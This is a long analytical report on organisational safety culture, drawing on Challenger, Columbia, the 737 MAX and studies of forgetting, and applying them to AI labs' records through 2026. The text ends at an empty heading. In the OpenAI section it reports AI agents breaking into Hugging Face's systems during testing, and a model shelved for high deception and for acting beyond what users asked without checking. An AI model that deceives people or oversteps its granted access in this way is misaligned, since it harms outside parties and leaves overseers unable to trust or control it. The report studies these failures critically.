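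In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues found that a group's overall safety climate score was more strongly linked to accidents (−0.39) than one person's perceptions were (−0.14). This fits the idea that culture is shared. But accidents also influence climate. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted a company's climate (−0.29) slightly better than its climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). The link between climate and injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. One possible reason is that the climate changes after the survey. If so, a good score from three years ago is weak evidence about a company today.

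Accident records are also unreliable. Tahira Probst and colleagues compared official injury logs with medical insurance data for 38 construction contractors in the United States. Companies with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for companies with a good one. A better culture can therefore make the official record look worse, and studies that rely on such records may underestimate how much culture reduces injuries.

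Experiments provide stronger evidence. In one published in 2002, Zohar gave supervisors at a maintenance centre weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers. The supervisors began to discuss it more often, and minor injuries fell. This suggests that the behaviour of a few supervisors can change much faster than the culture of an industry.

Nearly all of this research concerns everyday injuries, which may have different causes from disasters. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. An AI lab has a harder problem because it has no record of catastrophes to check its scores against. It could compare them with smaller incidents, such as a data leak or a model failing to follow instructions, but nobody knows how well small incidents predict large ones.

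Silbey's more basic objection is that measuring culture through individual attitudes shifts responsibility onto the workers with the least power and distracts from conflicts of interest inside the organisation. For example, a survey could find that an AI lab's engineers have excellent attitudes to safety even if the chief executive alone decides when to release a model.

### Why AI may be harder

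David Manheim, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, thinks AI needs a safety culture but lacks most of what sustained one in other industries. Without a safety culture, he expects audits and standards to become box-ticking exercises, much like the emissions tests that car makers cheated on.

The first thing missing in AI is agreement about the danger. Everyone at an airline knows what a crash is, while people who work on AI disagree about whether to worry most about biased decisions, criminals or a loss of human control. *Unsafe at any AUC*, which draws on the same disasters as Manheim, rejects planning for hypothetical future AI systems. If experts on safety culture can't agree which risks count, an AI lab's staff will probably find it hard too.

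Manheim also argues that people stay careful when danger is close to them. A pilot who ignores a fault may die in the crash. Most of the AI harms he considers are rare, lie in the future or fall on people outside the company, so an engineer can skip precautions for years and see nothing go wrong. Engineers also have little to practise, because checklists and drills work for dangers that people already understand, and nobody has a tested drill for an AI system that deceives its developers.

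According to Manheim, AI researchers also picked up habits from academia, which taught them to share their work openly and rarely consider its risks, and from start-ups, which taught them to move fast. Even safety research lacks some of the habits of dangerous industries. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and with so few papers, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as 28%.

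Manheim adds that AI companies don't hire for safety culture and, unlike airlines or nuclear operators, don't put safety before profit. This contrast overstates how consistently the older industries put safety first. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant kept running while its operators slept, and commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX. Such industries developed their better habits over decades, usually after accidents, with pressure from regulators and insurers.

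In 2023, Raymond Arnold considered a plan in which AI labs use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and stop if they can't show that the next step is safe. For this to work, everyone with influence over the project has to treat being ready to stop as a central part of the job.

Arnold gives several reasons why that is hard to organise. Caution is tedious, and engineers who have sat through pointless security procedures may work around useful ones. Warning signs may be subtle, especially when noticing them would mean abandoning a major plan. A pause also leaves hundreds of people with nothing to do and worried about their jobs, so managers come under pressure to end it. Researchers who disagree with the pause can leave and continue the same work for a competitor.

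Managers Arnold spoke to seemed to rank these problems among their top seven priorities. He thinks they have to be in the top three, because an organisation can't really pursue seven priorities at once. He also cites a group of five hospitals in Iowa that reported far fewer serious safety failures after eight years of effort, though he wasn't sure how the hospitals had measured those failures. Many forecasts put the arrival of AI less than eight years away. Arnold therefore advises new labs to stay small until they have a good culture and a plan for keeping it as they grow.

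*Unsafe at any AUC* warns managers against trying to install a safety culture quickly. Culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, so the same training course can succeed in one company and become an empty ritual in another. But the paper also acknowledges that team training can substantially improve safety where it helps people challenge their superiors, as aviation tried to do. Managers can adopt particular practices quickly, even if they can't predict the resulting culture.

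### Audits and red-teaming in place of routine

Manheim proposes making up for the lack of routine by creating occasions when people have to think about future dangers. One such occasion is red-teaming, which *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes as a practice from the military and cybersecurity in which a designated team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. A lab that red-teams before every release gives its staff regular practice at looking for trouble without waiting for an accident.

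The practice can still become a formality. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites experiments in which a person told to play devil's advocate had little effect, because the others knew the dissent wasn't genuine. A red team could be just as ineffective if it lacks independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over the release. One reply to Arnold proposes copying companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars. They often have a separate testing team, sometimes larger than the design team, that tries to find as many important faults as possible. Managers have a strong reason to listen to the testers, because a missed fault can cost the company billions.

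Outside audits are another substitute. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to examine whole AI companies, with access to confidential records and interviews with staff. Automated checks would track what changes daily, while periodic, deeper reviews would cover what changes more slowly, such as safety culture. They too worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. Manheim thinks audits are most useful in companies that already care about safety, which makes them a poor substitute where culture is weakest. But he thinks they have an immediate use even there, because an audit can make a company's lack of safety common knowledge.

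Companies need to face consequences for what safety reviews find. Reviews by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) matter to a utility partly because its rivals see its ranking and its insurer reads the report. Brundage and colleagues hope to create similar pressure on AI companies by having governments require audits of the AI systems they buy and clarify which AI risks insurers will cover.

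## How safety culture wears away

NASA had a safety programme and reviewed every space shuttle before launch, yet it lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Both times, its engineers had known for years about the fault that destroyed the shuttle. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger accident and used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which breaches of a safety standard come to seem normal because no disaster has followed.

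### Challenger and the comfort of past success

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's two booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. The erosion meant the design was flawed, but the shuttle had landed safely and each joint had a backup ring, so NASA kept flying.

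Damage to the shuttle's O-rings recurred on later flights, and NASA came to accept more of it. Engineers calculated how much of a ring could burn away before the joint leaked. When a ring burned a third of the way to that limit, NASA credited it with a safety factor of three, although the rings were not supposed to burn at all and so had no real margin. In 1985 gas got past the first ring in a joint and damaged the second. NASA formally banned launches, then waived the ban before every flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that managers at NASA and its contractor first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

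Each safe shuttle flight made the next one easier to approve, but a run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely. Some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, and 24 safe flights gave them little reason to doubt that estimate.

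### Deadlines and bad news

NASA was also in a hurry. It flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. Challenger's launch had already been delayed several times when forecasters predicted freezing weather for 28 January 1986. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. They feared that the boosters' rubber seals would respond too slowly in the cold. NASA's managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and the launch went ahead. Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

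*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that schedule pressure at NASA had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a launch was safe, but by then anyone who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers couldn't do so, partly because nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold. The lack of data was a good reason to wait, but NASA treated it as a weakness in the engineers' case.

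The officials who made the final decision didn't know about the engineers' continuing objections or the recent O-ring damage. The presidential commission thought the officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way information gets lost between departments and layers of management even when nobody hides it.

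Better communication might not have been enough. A direct line from the engineers to senior officials would have helped if the officials' only problem had been a lack of information. But the managers in between had come to see the damage as acceptable, so an honest report from them might have reassured the officials.

### Columbia and the fading of reforms

After the Challenger disaster, NASA redesigned the booster joint that had failed, hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and tightened its procedures. The new joint worked for the rest of the shuttle's life, but according to UT Austin News' *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016), the safety habits faded as deadlines became more important again.

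NASA's own requirements ruled out debris that could damage the space shuttle, but insulating foam broke off the fuel tank from the first flight onwards. The shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that one part of the tank had lost foam on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Three months before Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam hit one of Atlantis's boosters. The management researcher Vinit Desai argues in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that NASA did little to follow this up because the mission had succeeded.

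In January 2003 foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for satellite photographs of the wing, but managers refused and, as with Challenger, expected the engineers to prove that there was a danger. Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven people on board. At the time NASA was trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station, and had given managers a screensaver that counted down to it.

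The board thought NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, according to the Space.com article *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. The board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker evidence for her theory than it looks, because she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. Still, the known fault, the run of safe flights, the deadline and the rejected warnings are facts whether or not her theory is right.

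### When regulators stop checking

An outside regulator might notice problems that insiders no longer see, but the Boeing 737 MAX's regulator had also stopped looking closely. One of these airliners crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data.

Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing, which needed a quick answer to a new Airbus, modified the 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. It also spared airlines expensive simulator training. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more power over the plane and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing also told regulators that the system's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence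 of safety, even though the airliner's version differed in important ways.

The regulator, the FAA, let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. This was practical because Boeing's engineers knew the plane best, and decades of mostly good results had made it look safe to rely on them. Barkett and colleagues think that trust gradually replaced independent checks. They cite a congressional investigation that found FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns.

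Boeing's past success had reassured both the company and its regulator, so Boeing's safety culture and the regulator's oversight weakened together. If two such safeguards each fail one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both fail together one time in a hundred. But when the same run of good luck weakens both, they could fail together as often as one time in ten.

### New staff and lost staff

A culture can also fade because the staff changes, even if everyone keeps the same views. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, half of its employees have been there for less than a year and three-quarters for less than two. Newcomers then learn many of their habits from other newcomers.

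In the online naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, a minority of about a quarter could overturn an established convention. If a company grows by a third in a year, about a quarter of its staff are new. But the participants planted by the researchers all pushed for the same name, while new employees bring different habits and usually want to fit in, so a company can't use the result to work out how fast it can safely grow.

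The evidence on departures is better. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) studied ambulance companies in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. It tracked each paramedic's performance to separate the skills that paramedics forgot from the experience that companies lost when newcomers replaced veterans. Staff turnover hurt performance twice as much as forgetting did.

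Reshuffling staff can have a similar effect. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* examines the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about a sixth as much labour as the first, but later planes took more. Production had slumped and recovered, and Lockheed often couldn't rehire the workers it had laid off. Under union seniority rules, a single vacancy could also move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs.

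Lockheed suffered another setback when it introduced a new version of the plane. The two versions were quite similar, but Benkard estimates that only about 70% of their production tasks overlapped. An AI lab may have the same trouble when it replaces a model, since testers who know the old model's weaknesses have to learn the new one's.

### How fast organisations forget

Most measurements of forgetting concern how well an organisation does its ordinary work. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They estimated how an organisation's earlier failures and successes affected its chance of another failure, and how quickly that effect faded. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that organisations learned more from failures than from successes and remembered those lessons for longer.

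*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (Agrawal and Muthulingam, 2015) covers 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. Quality gains from these projects faded a little more slowly than gains from experience alone. The table gives the approximate share left after a year in each study, and the half-life if the loss continues at the same rate.

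| What the organisation had learned | Left after one year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital launches: lessons from failures | 89% | 6 years |
| Orbital launches: lessons from successes | 34% | 8 months |
| Car parts: gains from quality projects | 87% | 5 years |
| Car parts: gains from experience alone | 84% | 4 years |
| Lockheed airliners: production experience | 61% | 17 months |

If the lessons of Challenger had faded at the same rate as lessons from failed launches, about 14% would have remained when Columbia broke up 17 years later.

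These half-lives are less reliable than they look. An early study of American shipyards in the Second World War implied that only about 3% of a yard's experience survived a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the original records in the National Archives and found much slower forgetting, perhaps none. None of these studies measured whether staff felt able to stop a launch.

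*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) came closer to measuring caution. It developed a theory from the two shuttle accidents and tested it on drug companies. Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug from the market. Afterwards these companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials. Then their caution declined and they turned back to innovation, which led to new errors.

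UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that researchers blame the decline on staff turnover, new executives, pressure from investors and complacency after a quiet period. But some of the decline may be innocent, since regulators can demand extra tests after an error and a company may test less later because it has finished those tests.

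### How success leads to cuts

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues modelled NASA's safety culture as a feedback loop. When safety work prevents accidents for some years, managers conclude that the risk is low and that the work costs money without achieving much, so they cut its budget and move good people elsewhere. Successful launches also raise expectations, and managers set more ambitious schedules. Risk grows, but accidents are rare enough that nothing seems wrong for years. Eventually an accident brings the money and attention back, and the loop starts again.

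NASA's history fits this pattern. Between 1993 and 2002, with no shuttle lost since Challenger, the shuttle programme's workforce fell from about 30,000 to about 17,500. NASA was under pressure to save money throughout that time, and the clean record made the cuts easier to defend.

The simple model of build-up and decay held the yearly effort *a* constant, but in Leveson's loop managers reduce *a* because the stock is preventing accidents. Suppose one unit of effort a year has kept a stock with a ten-year half-life steady at 14.4 units, and managers then halve the effort. The stock will eventually fall to 7.2 units, but after five years it will still be at 85% of its original level. Managers who check at that point could reasonably think the cut did no harm. Decay is therefore harder to notice in a more durable culture.

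In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, Liu and Triantis simulated a similar loop, in which attention to safety rises after a serious error and then erodes. In the simulation, organisations that cared more about safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. The simulation used no new data, so it doesn't show how often this loop occurs in real organisations.

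### Whether AI developers are drifting too

Barkett and colleagues think frontier developers face the same conditions as NASA and Boeing. Competition among companies, and between the United States and China, makes a safety test that could delay a release look like an obstacle. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, the company takes this as proof that the model and the tests are good. Warnings from safety researchers may not reach the people who decide on releases. Developers largely write and enforce their own safety policies, while outsiders lack the expertise to check them.

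Barkett and colleagues add that AI developers face all of this at once, and are much younger than NASA or Boeing were. NASA drifted from mature procedures, but a young industry has no settled standard, so whatever its companies do can become the standard without anyone noticing a deviation.

Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that had disasters, which seriously weakens the comparison. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. If every organisation that had a disaster was under production pressure beforehand, but so were 90% of those that never had one, finding that pressure at an AI lab would multiply the odds of disaster by only 1.1.

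Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and they take this as a sign that it is widespread. If it is that common in industries where most organisations never have a catastrophe, it can't be enough on its own to cause one. Some deviations are also reasonable. By 2003 NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and almost none of those parts ever did any harm. A part that does cause a disaster is much easier to identify afterwards.

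An engineer can remove a rocket's O-ring and measure the erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. Barkett and colleagues think this makes drift more dangerous, because people can't correct problems they can't see. It also makes drift harder to establish. However, AI developers know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Many employ substantial safety teams and publish research on how their own systems might fail. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the incentives stay the same, but they admit that this is hard to verify.

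One proposed test looks at how developers revise their published safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety findings and make its thresholds stricter or more precise. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitive events and become more permissive. The timing of a revision would be more informative than its direction, since a company might relax a rule because good evidence showed it was too strict.

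### Where decay was slower

The suppliers that Agrawal and Muthulingam studied lost the gains from better production processes, but not those from quality assurance. Knowledge also lasted longer when suppliers built it into technology than when it depended on routines or particular people. In the shuttle program, too, the redesigned joint outlasted the habits NASA adopted at the same time. An AI lab could similarly build a safety check into the software it uses to release models. Managers could still remove the check, but they would have to do so deliberately, whereas a habit can fade without anyone deciding to drop it.

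Organisations can also learn from near misses, but Madsen and Desai found that they learn little from these or from small failures. Desai recommends analysing both so that organisations can learn before a major failure happens. NASA could have investigated the foam that hit Atlantis as thoroughly as it later investigated the Columbia accident. Aviation's confidential reports and the nuclear industry's peer reviews make this kind of learning routine.

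The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, may be the best example of a safety culture that lasted. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. The last of these, the Thresher, sank with 129 people on board, and the navy started SUBSAFE within months. In the next half-century it lost no submarine that the programme had certified. Leveson has studied SUBSAFE, and the Columbia investigators presented it as a model for NASA. The programme requires documented evidence that critical parts are sound, and a project manager can't waive its rules unless a separate technical authority agrees. Staff also take a yearly refresher course that covers the loss of the Thresher, so people who joined decades later still learn why the rules exist.

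Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend that AI labs have safety teams that can halt a release and don't answer to the managers trying to ship it. They also want separate evidence of safety for each new model, whatever the record of earlier models. NASA's experience after Challenger suggests that hiring more safety staff won't achieve this if the people they are supposed to check still control the budget and schedule. SUBSAFE's success may also be hard to repeat in a company, because the navy had no customers to lose if a submarine was late.

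## What the record of AI companies shows

Barkett and colleagues expect frontier developers to drift as NASA and Boeing did. The best test would be a safety climate survey that had asked each company's staff the same questions every year since 2021. Without one, outsiders have to judge from the teams a company sets up and closes, its changes to safety policy, resignations and the releases it holds back.

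Among these signs, a decision that required a company to sacrifice something is better evidence of its safety culture than a new team or a speech. Much of this stronger evidence dates from 2026, when AI models became dangerous enough that caution required substantial sacrifices.

### OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups.

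OpenAI also had a Mission Alignment team, meant to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by the technology journalist Casey Newton that the company had dismantled the team. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly at about the same time, according to Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026).

Closing a safety team is fairly weak evidence that a lab's safety culture has declined, because safety specialists may have more influence when they work alongside the people who build the models than when they have their own department. But an AI lab that scatters a research group may lose knowledge even if nobody leaves, as Lockheed lost some of its experience when it moved workers into unfamiliar jobs.

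Meanwhile, OpenAI's formal procedures have grown. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and advises the company's leaders, and the board can reverse the leaders' decisions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for each of these arrangements. However, the leaders can override the advisory group, and the expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) wants OpenAI to end that power. A tester's warning can therefore reach the chief executive through a formal process, but the chief executive can still set it aside unless the board intervenes.

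During testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some evaluations while it added monitoring and guardrails, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic did the same after a similar incident. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who described the Hugging Face incident as the start of a broader shift in how AI labs think about building larger models safely.

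In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company was ready to announce a broad release, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. Four days earlier it had begun training a significantly more powerful model, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

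The best evidence that OpenAI's safety culture has grown came on 28 September, when the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version planned for October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them. Falling short in testing was enough to stop the release, whereas NASA's engineers had to prove before the Challenger launch that going ahead would be dangerous.

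Still, OpenAI had commercial reasons to be careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second incident like the one at Hugging Face could have been very expensive. Its sacrifice was also limited, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The episode shows that OpenAI will accept a short delay, but a year's delay with a competitor in the lead would be much harder to accept.

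Jain also said that development should be safe whether a model is inside the company or with its users. OpenAI hasn't always worked that way. It told the Future of Life Institute that its staff had used a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. A spokesperson told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that OpenAI has since adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

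### Anthropic

Anthropic started with a concern for safety that other companies would have had to build. Seven people who left OpenAI founded it in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders had left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. Some of these employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. The company had a safety team before it had a product, and it hired most of its early staff from the AI safety community.

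By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees. Growing from seven people to 5,000 in five years means multiplying the staff by about 3.7 every year, and at that rate nearly three-quarters of employees have been there for less than a year. Anthropic probably grew fastest at the beginning, so the real share is likely to be lower, but few of its staff can have learned its habits from the founders. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

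Staff also do less of the work themselves, and engineers' careful habits can protect only the work they do or check. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports Anthropic's disclosure that by May 2026 its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software.

The most disputed change at Anthropic is to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, version 3 removed the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic would now only consider a pause, and its decision would depend partly on competitors.

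The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because the 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. The argument for loosening the promise further is that a careful company that stops alone leaves the lead to less careful ones. The objection is that competition was the pressure a promise to pause had to withstand. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

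The test of whether a company is learning or drifting gives a mixed result here. The new version is more permissive and depends more on competitors, which both suggest drift. But Anthropic dropped its promise openly and published its reasons at length, whereas in normalization of deviance standards slip unnoticed.

At about the same time, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon, a major customer, unrestricted use of its AI because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The refusal shows that Anthropic would give up revenue for a principle, and OpenAI's quick deal supports Anthropic's worry about acting alone.

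Anthropic sometimes holds back a model from release but still uses it internally. In August 2026 it disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and other work. It had no plans to release the model and described it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The accompanying 186-page report concluded that the company wouldn't have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards the report described.

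In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a public post. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

Researchers had given similar warnings when leaving AI companies before, but this time two senior people still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of the account, Nolan reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more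 senior employees were more worried. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and investors valued it at about $1.76 trillion by the end of the day. Its president, Daniela Amodei, praised the company's safety-first culture at the stock exchange, while Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic was trying to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety as well as commercially.

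A stock market listing exposes a company to the pressure that helped to weaken NASA's culture, because shareholders who have seen rapid growth come to expect more of it. Dario Amodei has promised to resist commercial and political pressure, and not to speed up training and deployment until Anthropic is confident enough of safety and human control, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). A spokesperson also told Mills that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of a recent model (the first main stage of building it) to allow for more security. How much the delay reveals about the company's culture depends on how long it lasted and who asked for it.

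### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework has become broader and vaguer. Version 3, from September 2025, gave more attention to manipulation, to AI systems that pursue unintended goals and to the company's own use of its models. But the previous version named three bodies that could be involved in decisions, while the new one refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so employees can no longer learn from the policy who would hear a warning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Version 3 also introduced a provision that lets the company justify a release partly by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute cited staff dissent over military contracts and complaints of retaliation at the company.

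Meta started from a low base and has improved. It now describes dangerous scenarios in more detail, runs more tests and pays outsiders who find certain flaws related to catastrophic risks. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but found that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases. Staff who see that are unlikely to trust the policy.

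The evidence of decline is strongest at xAI. In February 2025 the company published a draft framework with specific limits on dangerous capabilities and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. That July it released the model Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests. In the final framework, published in August, xAI left out the limits and promised only that it "may" give outside testers access to fuller versions of what it publishes. A company that had learned something from its tests would have had reason to explain the change, though this sequence doesn't prove that xAI dropped the limits because Grok 4 had exceeded them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, though it had promised to share those results. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

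### What outside scores can measure

For SaferAI's December 2025 rating, researchers scored each of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Writing "we may" earns less than "we will". At least two other researchers checked every score for consistency.

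One criterion is risk culture, roughly whether awareness of danger is part of daily work. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, did best with 75%, for commitments such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory information security training. xAI also got 50%, partly for writing that it might survey employees about important future developments.

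The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses a wider range of evidence. For its July 2026 index, it collected company documents, news reports, test results and answers to a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. The table compares the results with the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and with SaferAI's overall ratings.

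| Company | Safety index, July 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 | SaferAI's framework rating, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | 21% |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | 16% |

Four of the five companies improved slightly over the year, but the institute had changed its indicators and added a reviewer, which could explain such small gains. Those changes are less likely to explain why xAI's score fell by almost half. OpenAI's trend depends on the starting point, since its grade fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 edition and the latest one. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

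The index also measures much more than culture. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could reject that position and still have engineers who feel free to stop a launch. Because the index averages six areas, a company can also offset a broken promise in one area with openness in another, and Anthropic's score barely changed in the year it gave up its commitment to pause.

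The two ratings disagree most about xAI. SaferAI gave xAI's framework the same score for risk culture as Anthropic's, seven months before the institute reported finding no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that a company can promise a lot and not follow through. A framework can also make a company look worse than it is. SaferAI rated Google DeepMind's framework slightly below Meta's because its wording is less firm, but the institute's experts, who also looked at research and testing, rated Google DeepMind well above Meta.

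The law may make documents even less informative. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague. A company's written commitments could therefore become weaker while its daily practice stayed the same.

A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. The institute's reviewers disagreed about companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, where nobody had reported a case of whistleblowing or retaliation. Staff there may have nothing to complain about, may be afraid to speak, or may work somewhere that journalists rarely investigate. The institute recognises that its method may undervalue safety culture because the method relies on practices that outsiders can observe and document.

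### What the staff's alarm means

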